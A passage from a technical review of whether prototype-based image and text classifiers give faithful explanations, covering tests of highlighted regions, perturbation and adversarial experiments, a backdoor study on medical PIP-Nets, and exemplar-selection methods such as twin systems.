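Moving prototypes and restricting weights can change a classifier's answers, so the researchers compared accuracy with and without the repair, using up to five language models and five tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.72 percentage points for Proto-lm and 0.64 for a third design, ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.94 for ProtoTex. Some of ProtoTex's losses were large, although the researchers describe the losses as minor. The largest was on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy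 with BART-large fell from 77.6 to 63.1 per cent. With BERT-base it fell from 66.7 to 53.0 per cent, close to the accuracy expected from guessing between two answers. With Llama-2-7b, the largest model, accuracy on the same task barely changed.

Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that ProtoTex suffers because it does not assign its prototypes to classes before training. A prototype's nearest training text may then belong to a different class from the one the prototype had come to represent, so projecting the prototype onto that text would change what it represents. ProtoPNet avoids this by projecting each prototype only onto patches from its own class.

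Proto-lm and ProtoPatient, then, can display texts that are used in the computation with little or no loss of accuracy, so the original designs had no good reason to show anything else. This repair does not explain the underlying language model. Koulogeorge and colleagues list as a limitation that the explanation is only as interpretable as the model that turned the texts into vectors. A repaired classifier's explanation can correctly show that a clinical note was close to a particular training note and that this closeness raised the total for a diagnosis, but a doctor may still be unable to tell which words made the two notes close.

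## Tests of location: whether the highlighted image region is the part that mattered

Prototype networks for images draw a box around part of a photograph to show what made it similar to a training example, but the box may be in the wrong place even when the similarity score is right.

ProtoPNet draws its boxes on an enlarged copy of its 7 by 7 map of similarity scores. This assumes that each cell reflects the pixels at the matching place in the photograph. ProtoTree enlarges its map in the same way, but first sets every cell except the highest-scoring one to zero. The enlarged map looks smooth and detailed only because the computer fills in the pixels between 49 values. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues warn in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2024) that non-experts will think the method has estimated the importance of every pixel.

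The classification does not use the assumption. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest of the 49 scores wherever it occurs, so shuffling the cells would move most of the boxes without changing any class total. The weighted sum can therefore be exact even if every box is in the wrong place.

### How one cell comes to depend on the whole picture

Most of these networks have convolutional encoders. Each layer produces a grid of values, and each value depends on a small window of the previous layer's grid. A value's receptive field is the region of the photograph that can affect it. If every window is 3 by 3, a value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5 and one in the third on 7 by 7.

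The field grows much faster if the layers also shrink the grid by moving the window two steps at a time. Each layer then widens the field by twice the spacing, in pixels, between neighbouring values in the layer below. The table describes a simple encoder in which the first five layers each halve the grid and the last three keep it at 7 by 7.

| Layer | Grid | Spacing between values (pixels) | Width of receptive field (pixels) |
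|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 63 |
| 6 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 127 |
| 7 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 191 |
| 8 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 255 |

After eight layers, the middle cell can depend on any pixel of a photograph 224 pixels wide, although it takes up only 32 pixels of the enlarged map's width. Real encoders often have dozens of layers. Carmichael and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes receptive fields exactly. In most of the encoders used in earlier part-prototype networks, the average field covered the whole image. The smallest average, in VGG19, was about 70 per cent.

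A receptive field includes every pixel that can affect a cell, however slightly. Pixels near its centre usually have more effect, so the boxes could still be roughly right in practice. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, proved with a counterexample that this is not guaranteed. Their network has two layers, in which each cell copies the value diagonally above and to its left. Given a 3 by 3 image with a single bright pixel at the top left, the first layer moves the bright value to the centre. The second moves it again and shrinks the grid to 2 by 2, which leaves it at the bottom right. Enlarging that grid to the size of the image highlights the bottom right, where every pixel is blank. This network is artificial, so only experiments can show how inaccurate the boxes are in real ones.

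### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If the highlighted pixels produced the similarity score, blacking them out should lower it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). They ranked each photograph's pixels by their values in the enlarged map, blacked out up to 2 per cent of them in steps of 0.1 per cent, and averaged the share of the original score that remained. An average near 1 means the blacked-out pixels hardly affected the score.

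They compared enlargement with a random ranking and with two methods that trace the score back through the encoder, relevance propagation and SmoothGrads. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the picture. The table gives the results for test photographs with a ResNet50 encoder.

| Network and pictures | Enlargement | Relevance propagation | SmoothGrads | Random ranking |
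|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's highlighted pixels do only slightly better than random pixels on these tests. ProtoPNet does better on bird images, probably because they are cropped so that the bird fills more of the picture, which makes the highlighted region less likely to miss it.

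A misplaced box can also make a sound network look biased, because someone who sees a box around a branch will suspect that the network identifies birds by their surroundings. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how often patches missed the bird, using the bird outlines in CUB-200. They counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. With enlargement, 51.9 per cent of ProtoTree's patches in test photographs were irrelevant, as were 35.4 per cent of its prototypes. With relevance propagation, both figures were 0.5 per cent. The network and its decisions were the same in both cases, so the drawing method had created most of the apparent bias. It is less clear how much the network really relies on the background, because SmoothGrads, which also beat enlargement in the deletion test, still put 14.5 per cent of the test patches there.

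Xu-Darme and colleagues also deleted pixels to estimate how much of a picture affects a score. They used relevance propagation to choose which pixels to delete from the prototypes' training images. In ProtoPNet with a ResNet50 encoder, deleting less than 2 per cent of the picture removed 80 per cent of the score. The same drop took deleting about 7 per cent in ProtoTree and in ProtoPNet with VGG19.

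These areas are far smaller than the receptive fields, but the similarity formula may account for part of the difference. A prototype is at distance zero from its own training patch, where ProtoPNet's score is about 9.2 and falls steeply as distance increases. A squared distance of 0.19 lowers it by 80 per cent. ProtoTree's score, which Xu-Darme and colleagues write as exp(−d²), would fall by only 17 per cent over the same distance. A small deletion can therefore greatly reduce ProtoPNet's score without removing most of what the encoder used.

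### Changing everything else

The reverse test leaves the box unchanged and alters the rest of the picture. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the highest-scoring prototype in each CUB-200 test photograph and drew its box, this time around the top 10 per cent of the enlarged map. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for limited changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, no change outside could lower it.

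| Network | Fall in the prototype's score | Mismatch between old and new boxes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

ProtoPNet's top score fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside the box had changed. TesNet's top score fell very little, which Sacha and colleagues attribute mainly to how the model measures similarity.

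The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. The area outside one prototype's box contains parts of the bird that other prototypes match, so changing that area can alter their scores even if every box is accurate. This may be why ProtoTree lost the most accuracy even though its top score fell by only 6.5 per cent. The falls in the top score are also limited evidence, because they come from changes designed to do as much damage as possible. They show that outside pixels can affect the score, but not how much those pixels contributed to it in the original photograph.

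Training can reduce this dependence. Sacha and colleagues ran each training picture through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in about half the training pictures with grey or noise. The same attack then lowered ProtoPNet's top score by only 1.7 per cent, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76 per cent. The second pass adds about 40 per cent to the training time. The method worked less well for ProtoPool, whose score still fell by 8.4 per cent, and the strongest penalty cut ProtoTree's accuracy from 82.5 to 72.4 per cent. The receptive fields also remain as large as before, so a different kind of change outside the box might still lower the score.

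### Tracing the score back to the pixels

Other repairs leave the trained network unchanged and replace the enlarged map. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) adapts relevance propagation to ProtoPNet. The method takes a prototype's whole similarity score and divides it among the numbers in the vector of the cell that produced it, giving the largest shares to those closest to the prototype's. It then works back through the encoder, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has 6 points and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its value, they receive 4 and 2 points. At the end, every pixel has a share of the score.

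Gautam and colleagues also showed that enlarged maps can hide a real fault. They added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic-sign photographs. A ProtoPNet trained on these photographs recognised every stop sign with a square but only 6.5 per cent of those without one. The obvious remedy is to delete the prototypes that respond to the square. In the enlarged maps, only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to do so, and deleting them cut accuracy on signs with squares from 100 to 21.6 per cent.

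Deleting the two prototypes seemed to work until the researchers retrained the final weights. With the other eight prototypes unchanged, accuracy on signs with squares rose again to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent, so the remaining prototypes must also have encoded the square. In a second network, for which only half the training signs had squares, the enlarged maps again pointed to two prototypes, but deleting them changed nothing. Relevance propagation showed that all ten responded to the square. The retraining result is especially useful because it does not depend on relevance propagation being correct.

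Carmichael and colleagues obtained more mixed results for relevance propagation. They started with a random image, restored the photograph's pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the similarity score recovered, with values near 1 indicating fast recovery. Relevance propagation scored higher than enlargement with a small ResNet18 encoder (0.95 to 0.88) but lower with a ResNet50 (0.34 to 0.42). They also found that the available code worked only with ResNet encoders and was hard to extend. Relevance propagation is also a post-hoc method, which conflicts with ProtoPNet's aim of making post-hoc explanation unnecessary.

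Wolf and colleagues used Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the result when it is added to a set of other pixels, taken over sets of every size. A baseline value replaces the missing pixels. The Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the results for the full picture and the baseline. The exact calculation is impossible for a photograph because the number of sets doubles with each additional pixel. Even an efficient approximation took about 90 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The method also requires removing the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score.

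To test the maps, Wolf and colleagues deleted the pixels each map ranked as most important from each prototype's own training image. By their measure, which uses squared distances, deleting the pixels chosen using Shapley values moved the image over a thousand times further from the prototype than deleting those chosen using the enlarged map. The factor would be much smaller on the logarithmic scale of ProtoPNet's scores. On chest X-rays, the enlarged maps placed almost all the prototypes in the background of the image, while the Shapley maps covered parts of the lungs.

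But the Shapley maps also spread over most of the picture, including much of the background in the bird photographs. This is compatible with the finding that relevance propagation puts almost all of ProtoTree's patches on the bird, because those patches show only the top 2 per cent of pixels. Wolf and colleagues conclude that no crop of a training image can properly represent a prototype. If they are right, placing the box more accurately may not fix the explanation "this part looks like that part", because the score may not belong to any one part.

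### Limiting what a cell can depend on

A network can also be designed so that the highlighted region is the part that mattered. In PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues take the patch vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder, where receptive fields are smaller, and highlight the exact receptive field of the best-matching cell. The table shows the results on uncropped CUB-200 photographs.

| Encoder | Average receptive field (share of picture) | Accuracy |
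|---|---|---|
| VGG11, earlier layer | 8.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, earlier layer | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG16, later layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, later layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

Performance is 6.4 percentage points lower when the encoder's receptive field covers about a tenth of the picture instead of all of it, although the encoders differ in other ways too. A tenth of the picture is a square about 70 pixels wide, which is a reasonable size for a bird's head. A field covering 52 or 70 per cent of the picture may include the whole bird, so a correct box of that size provides little information about parts. With the VGG13 encoder, recovering the original similarity score required restoring 13.0 per cent of the pixels in the order given by the new map, compared with 84.1 per cent in the order given by the enlarged map.

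Comparisons with older networks probably make PixPNet look worse than it is. Carmichael and colleagues found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, while they used a separate set of photographs to guide PixPNet's training.

### Why a stable location is not enough

Many papers now assess locations with two scores that Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. Both use the points that mark body parts in the CUB-200 photographs. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that highlight the same body part in different photographs. In the version that Carmichael and colleagues describe, a prototype counts as consistent if some body part falls inside its region in at least 80 per cent of the photographs where that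 part is visible. The region is 72 by 72 pixels for every encoder.

The stability score measures whether a prototype still highlights the same body parts after the researchers add noise to the picture. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports it as a percentage of prototypes. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset with precise annotations of the birds' parts.

The scores depend on how the researchers draw the region as well as on the network. One PixPNet with a VGG16 encoder has a consistency of 69.5 and a stability of 51.6 when the region comes from the receptive field. With the same prototypes and classifications, consistency falls to 44.1 and stability to 42.4 when the region comes from enlargement.

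Perfect scores for consistency and stability would still not show that the highlighted part caused the classifier's output. Suppose an encoder recognised the species from the whole photograph and stored the result in whichever cell lay over the bird's head. The box would be on the head in every photograph and noise would not move it, so both scores would be 100. Yet painting over the head might not change the output. Existing networks come close to this. *Keeping Parts Honest* reports a consistency of 63.0 and a stability of 79.3 for a recent prototype classifier by Zhu and colleagues, the best figures among the older designs it compared. When a highlighted part was replaced with the picture's mean colour, the classifier still assigned that part 85.6 per cent of its original evidence.

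### Encoding each part alone

The classifier by Zhu and colleagues is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and uses attention to mix information between them. Any patch can affect any other from the first layer, so using an earlier layer, as PixPNet does, would not help. To measure the effect of this mixing, *Keeping Parts Honest* ran each region that an explanation highlights through the encoder with no other patches present. The table gives accuracy on CUB-200. The ProtoPNet here has a transformer encoder instead of the original convolutional one.

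| Network | Whole picture | Highlighted regions encoded alone | Alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' classifier | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

Part of the collapse in accuracy must occur because the networks were not trained on isolated fragments. PDiscoFormer recovers almost completely once the researchers retrain its last layers, so its regions contain enough evidence to identify most birds, even though the original network also relied on the surroundings. The three networks at the top of the table recover much less.

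The paper's own classifier prevents such leaks by building a graph of isolated parts. It first separates the object from the background with a segmentation mask, which it obtains by comparing the features of several images. It then divides the object into six parts, which it learns to find without human labels. The transformer processes each part's patches separately, with all other patches removed from the input. Positions are relative to the centre of the part, so they do not reveal where the part was in the picture. The classifier compares the average vector for each part with each species' learned prototype for that part.

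Some evidence depends on two parts together and would be lost if the parts were only processed separately. The classifier therefore also processes each of the 15 possible pairs together in the last few layers and attributes the result to the pair, without changing the vectors for the single parts.

In the removal test, the researchers removed one part at a time from 200 test photographs and compared the effect of each removal with the contribution listed in the explanation. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly, was 0.94, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.34 for the best older design. Isolation makes a high correlation likely, because removing a part can directly change only its own contribution and those of the pairs that include it. Training the same model with full attention lowered the correlation to 0.31, which is a better indication that isolation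 is responsible.

The swap test replaces one part of an object with the same part from a photograph of another class, such as a bird's head with the head of another species. If information leaked in from the rest of the bird, the new head's contribution might still favour the original species. Across the datasets of closely related classes, the new part's contribution favoured the original class in at most 0.5 per cent of cases and the donor's class in 57 to 80 per cent. It favoured neither in the rest, roughly a fifth to two-fifths, so a single part is often not enough to identify a class even when nothing leaks.

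In the swap test, the contributions of the other parts changed by at most 0.044. One possible reason for the change is that the classifier weights each part by its share of the object's area. That weight and the division into parts both depend on the object's whole outline. Isolation keeps the rest of the picture out of a part's vector, but the rest of the object can still affect how the part is chosen and weighted.

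Isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same model using full attention. The segmentation mask discards the background, which can be legitimate evidence, as when water makes a ship more likely. The mask also does not stop information from leaking within the object. With full attention, a part still kept 86.0 per cent of its evidence after the researchers covered it with the mean colour, compared with 5.9 per cent with isolation.

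Leaks of this kind occur because the encoder mixes information across the image before the comparison with prototypes, not because of the comparison itself. They would affect any classifier that attributes evidence to regions of such an encoder's output. Prototype networks can therefore correctly show which image regions mattered with only a small loss of accuracy, but most existing ones do not, and drawing the box more precisely will not fix this.

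Isolating the part also does not connect it to the exemplar. As with PIP-Net, the training photographs in the explanation only illustrate the prototypes. When the explanation pairs one swallow's head with another's, the score uses the encoding of the first head but not the second.

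## Perturbation experiments: what makes the model call two images similar

A box can mark the right part of a photograph without showing why that part got a high score. To find out, researchers change the picture in a controlled way and measure how the similarity scores change.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if the network rates image patches as similar exactly when a person would. In their view, pointing out a similarity explains a decision only to someone who sees that similarity for the same reasons. Anyone else would have to interpret the encoder's vectors directly, which people can't do.

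The condition can fail in two ways. The network may give a high similarity score to patches that look nothing alike, or very different scores to patches that a person can hardly tell apart. Hoffmann and colleagues designed an experiment for each.

### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

The researchers trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200, each with a different encoder. For test photographs that a network classified correctly, they chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for pixel changes that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see.

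The procedure worked. In one example, the network gave the stomach an even higher score than it had given the head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so checking only its answers would not have revealed the change.

Most of the published evidence consists of examples from successful runs, but an appendix reports success rates. For each of 200 photographs, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the five highest-scoring prototypes, and counted the photograph as a success if at least one moved. They succeeded with 99.5 per cent of the photographs for one encoder and 93.0 per cent for another. This test is lenient, because the new location could be anywhere outside the old one, including right beside it. The rates measure how easily noise can move a match, but not how often the new match is absurd.

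Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures containing noise designed to mislead it, cut these rates only to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. It also cut accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent. The masking method of Sacha and colleagues reduces accuracy less, but it protects a match only from changes outside the box and not from noise inside it.

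An explanation that shows an absurd match can still be faithful. After the noise is added to the picture, the encoder produces a vector for the stomach that lies close to the head prototype, and the resulting score contributes to the class total. The display shows both correctly. Only the claim that the stomach resembles the head is false, and anyone who sees the match can tell, which gives them good reason to distrust the network.

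### A feature the display cannot show

The second experiment used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed all photographs of those species and trained three new ProtoPNets. Similar differences in compression could arise by accident in a dataset that combined pictures from several sources.

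They then took test photographs of the compressed species and compared the scores with and without compression. In the published examples, the score of the best-matching prototype fell sharply without compression, although the two versions of each photograph look almost the same. Different prototypes also came top, so a user would have seen a different explanation for what looked like the same picture.

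The table gives accuracy on the whole test set. The last two columns are for networks trained with a remedy that gave every training picture, whatever its species, a 50 per cent chance of being compressed.

| Encoder | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs | With remedy, compressed | With remedy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
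| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

About half of the test photographs are identical in the first two columns because they show species whose photographs the researchers never compressed, so the whole loss comes from the other half. For ResNet-18, an overall loss of 35 percentage points means a loss of about 71 points among the photographs that changed.

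With compression, the networks were also 3 to 5 points more accurate than the ProtoPNets from the first experiment, which had learned from ordinary photographs. This is probably because the compression traces alone narrowed the choice to half of the species.

This result matters more than the match between head and stomach. The network relied on traces that were a real and useful feature of the training data, but the explanation could not show this. A displayed training patch contains the traces along with a wing, a colour and a pattern of feathers, and a person will assume that the match concerns those visible features. Because the answer is right and the two patches look alike, a user has no reason to suspect a problem until photographs come from a different source. Hoffmann and colleagues expect such faults to be more serious in medical imaging, where scanners produce their own kinds of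 noise and a bad match is harder to recognise than with birds.

Random compression made accuracy almost the same for both versions of the test set and made the top scores much less erratic, although some of the problem remained. Accuracy on compressed photographs fell by a few points, but this hardly matters because those points came from compression traces. However, researchers have to suspect compression before they can randomise it, and the original explanations would not have led them to suspect it.

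### Changing one visual property at a time

Nauta and colleagues, who raised the question of what a match between two white pelicans depends on, proposed adding a "because" to each match. Their method makes five altered versions of a photograph:

- a shift in hue, which might turn a blue bird purple
- lower saturation, from averaging the picture with its greyscale version
- lower contrast, from blending it with a uniform grey
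- a distorted shape, from shifting the pixels along a wave
- less texture, from a filter that smooths away fine detail

The researchers adjusted the strength of each change so that all of them moved the encoder's vectors by the same average distance. Otherwise, hue might seem more important than shape only because they had changed it more.

The importance of a property is the original similarity score minus the score after that property is changed, measured at the same place in the image. Suppose a match scores 5, and its score falls to 3 when the hue changes and to 4.8 when the shape changes. The importance of hue is then 2 and that of shape is 0.2. To measure a property's overall importance to a prototype, the method averages these differences over all the training images, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well. A simple average would be misleading because an image without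 a beak gets a low score for a beak prototype, whatever its hue.

One prototype in Nauta and colleagues' ProtoPNet appears as a pair of red, webbed feet. It depended mostly on hue and little on shape, though a person might expect it to respond to webbed feet of any colour. As a check, they looked at the photographs of other species that best matched the prototype, and those birds had red feet that were not webbed. Hue mattered little for another prototype that seems to show a red eye. Its best matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. The method also distinguished between four white pelican prototypes that look much the same to a person. One depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

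The added "because" rests on a controlled comparison, so it supports a causal claim that the pair of pictures alone cannot support, namely that changing this property in this photograph lowered this score by this much. But the method tests only the five properties that the researchers varied. Compression traces are not among them, and since the smoothing filter would probably remove such traces too, a network that relied on them might appear to rely on texture. Smoothing can also alter shape slightly, as Nauta and colleagues acknowledge. Because each change affects the whole picture, a lower score may also be due to pixels far outside the box.

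The method's results can't be checked directly against the true reasons for a match, because no one knows them. Nauta and colleagues compared the importance scores from the training photographs with those from the test photographs and reported no significant difference. But the p-values they give are far below 0.05, which would normally indicate that the scores differ. The red feet and the striped eye are better evidence, because in those cases the method's result agreed with photographs that anyone can inspect.

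"Hue is important" also doesn't identify which hue. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) made this criticism in *LucidPPN* and built a network that processes colour separately. One branch receives a greyscale version of the picture. The other receives a small colour version and processes it one pixel at a time, so it has no information about shape. The network multiplies the two branches' scores, and the explanation shows grey patches next to a bar of the relevant colours.

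Pach and colleagues randomly shifted the hues of the bird photographs without changing their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 53.0 per cent and LucidPPN's from 81.9 to 71.7 per cent, while LucidPPN's greyscale branch on its own stayed at 80.3 per cent. Relying on colour is not a fault in a bird classifier, and a birdwatcher would struggle with those pictures too. Because the greyscale score cannot depend on hue, a LucidPPN user knows which part of a match is about colour, though the design doesn't separate shape from texture.

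Other researchers try to choose examples that look more like the input. In *Engram Memory Network*, the displayed examples were on average 17 per cent closer to the input than those of the best older design, according to two automated measures that approximate human judgement. Closer resemblance makes explanations more plausible, but it doesn't show what the scores depend on, since the patches in the compression experiment also looked alike.

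### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, made the displayed cases uninformative to see whether the classifier would still work. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a transformer encoder, to recognise the species in CUB-200. They then replaced its prototypes with encodings of patches from car photographs and fine-tuned the model. In another version, the new patches came from photographs of bird species not in CUB-200. The table shows accuracy on the usual bird photographs.

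| Encoder | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best encoder, the car prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and did as well as prototypes from other birds. In one explanation, the main reason for the label "Least Auklet" was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. In others, the blue parts of a bird matched the blue parts of a car.

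This is probably because the final layer needs numbers that differ from one species to another, and similarities to 2,000 varied points in latent space provide them, whatever the points represent. Similarly, distances to a few landmarks fix a position on a map whether the landmarks are churches or petrol stations. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) provides some support for this. In one experiment, a network for handwritten digits used random vectors as prototypes and kept them fixed while the rest of the network trained. It was about as accurate as a network with learned prototypes.

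High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network's prototypes are meaningful. The network does classify each bird by comparing it with the encodings of the car patches, but, as with the head and the stomach, the two don't look alike. Most people would notice a headlight in an explanation of a bird but miss a small patch of feathers from the wrong species.

A second set of experiments produced explanations that conceal the cause of a decision. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays, but tampered with the training so that a small mark in a picture changed the diagnosis. In one version, the explanation stayed close to the one for the unmarked picture, while in the other it showed misleading evidence for the new diagnosis. Across two datasets and three encoders, the mark changed 75 to 91 per cent of diagnoses in the first version and 78 to 97 per cent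 in the second. Accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by at most 6.4 points, and by at most 2.4 with the newest encoder.

The tampering sometimes failed, and the explanation then highlighted the mark. But reviewing all the prototypes before use would not have revealed the problem, because the pictures illustrating them didn't contain the mark.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest several defences but did not test any. They mainly propose concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and labelled in advance, such as "red wing", and then compute the answer from those concepts. Nobody can swap the concepts for car parts, and a user can compare each name with the picture. However, they knew of no attempt to hide a trigger in such a model, so its resistance to hidden triggers is a conjecture. They also mention an existing method in which people review and correct a network's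 prototypes. PIP-Net is already safe from the swap itself, because it stores no encodings of training patches.

### Whether the fragility of all neural networks is an excuse

Carefully designed noise misleads almost any neural network, and defenders of prototype networks can reply that these results therefore show nothing special about prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues also designed noise to change the label instead of the match, within the same limit of 8 per pixel, and it reduced the accuracy of their normally trained ProtoPNets to zero. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. The two ProtoPNets among them were about as vulnerable as ordinary networks, judged by accuracy.

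This is a good answer to the claim that prototypes make a classifier less reliable, but it doesn't show that the explanations can be trusted. An ordinary classifier gives no reasons, so its users know they have none to check. Prototype networks are supposed to let people inspect the reasoning and catch mistakes. If an image with a hidden mark can produce a normal-looking explanation for a wrong diagnosis, inspection may give false reassurance.

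The importance of these attacks depends on who could carry them out. Hoffmann and colleagues used the network's internal weights to calculate their noise, and Baniecki and Biecek needed control over the training. A hospital that trained its own model and kept it secure could reasonably set both risks aside, but a buyer of a finished model could not, because the supplier would have controlled the training.

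### Faults that need no attacker

The compression experiment is the clearest case of a fault that can arise in ordinary data. Random noise that isn't designed to mislead the network can also change where a prototype matches an image. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* reports stability scores for several designs, each with five encoders. After random noise was added, ProtoPNet's prototypes still highlighted the same body parts in 54 to 60 per cent of cases, and ProtoTree's in only 20 to 29 per cent. The paper's own design reached 64 to 72 per cent.

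The test is strict because it counts any change in which of 15 annotated body parts fall inside the highlighted region, so even a small shift at the region's edge can count. A prototype can also match different parts when no noise is added. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) found that a prototype for a snowmobile's skis also matched wheels and tracks.

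After ordinary training, similarity to a prototype can count as evidence against the class the prototype seems to represent. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* describes a network that separates handwritten zeros from other digits with 99.83 per cent accuracy. A decoder turns the network's four prototypes into pictures. One of them is a clear zero, but the final weights for that prototype favour "other digits" over "zero" by 66 to 34 per cent.

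The paper calls this signal decisive, which seems too strong. The network correctly labelled the 12 test images closest to the prototype, all of them zeros, so the other prototypes must have outweighed it. A user who saw only the picture would still get the direction of the evidence wrong. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* found the same fault in ProtoPNet, where the last stage of training can give a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that a close match with a photograph of that species lowers the species' total. Unlike reliance on compression traces, this fault is easy to find, because anyone with access to the final weights can check their signs.

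Baniecki and Biecek found another fault when they gave their medical PIP-Nets photographs of birds. The networks should have abstained but never did, and they treated about 65 per cent of the birds as similar to their training data. A network that finds medical prototypes in a photograph of a bird will also produce an explanation for it, with matching patches from skin lesions or X-rays.

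## Removal and retraining experiments: whether the examples cited shaped the output

Most models have no prototypes, and the examples used to explain their outputs come from a separate method that searches the training data. The direct test of whether such an example shaped the output is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models.

### Four ways to choose an exemplar

The simplest method shows the training example nearest to the input in latent space, much as Steerling-8B retrieves similar training texts. This is evidence that the model represents the two similarly, but not that training on the example affected the output.

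Kenny and Keane refined this method in 2019 with twin systems, which pair a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier meant to mimic it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) explains that the twin compares feature contributions instead of raw activations. A contribution is a feature's activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class.

Suppose a network has three features, with weights of 3, 1 and 0 for the predicted class. The input's activations are (2, 1, 5), training example A's are (2, 1, 0) and training example B's are (0, 3, 5). B is nearer to the input by raw activations, at a distance of 2.8 against 5 for A. But the twin compares contributions, which are the activations multiplied by their weights. These are (6, 1, 0) for both the input and A, and (0, 3, 0) for B, so the twin shows A. B matches the input exactly only in the third feature, which has no effect on the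 score.

The twin therefore rests on a stronger claim, that the exemplar and the input share the features that produced the score. For example, when a network misread a handwritten 6 as a 1, the twin showed a training image of a 1 that helped to explain the mistake. But like the nearest neighbour, it doesn't show what the network would have done if that image had been left out of training.

Researchers built twin systems before the term existed. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) describes a South Korean group that began comparing ways of weighting features in about 1999. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) counts 21 earlier twin systems and notes that most of this research included no controlled tests with users.

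Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a model's output, and their exemplars are the examples with the largest estimated effect. A surrogate is a more readable model that researchers train to imitate the original. Its exemplars explain the original model only if both models reach their answers in the same way.

### Why a surrogate's agreement is weak evidence

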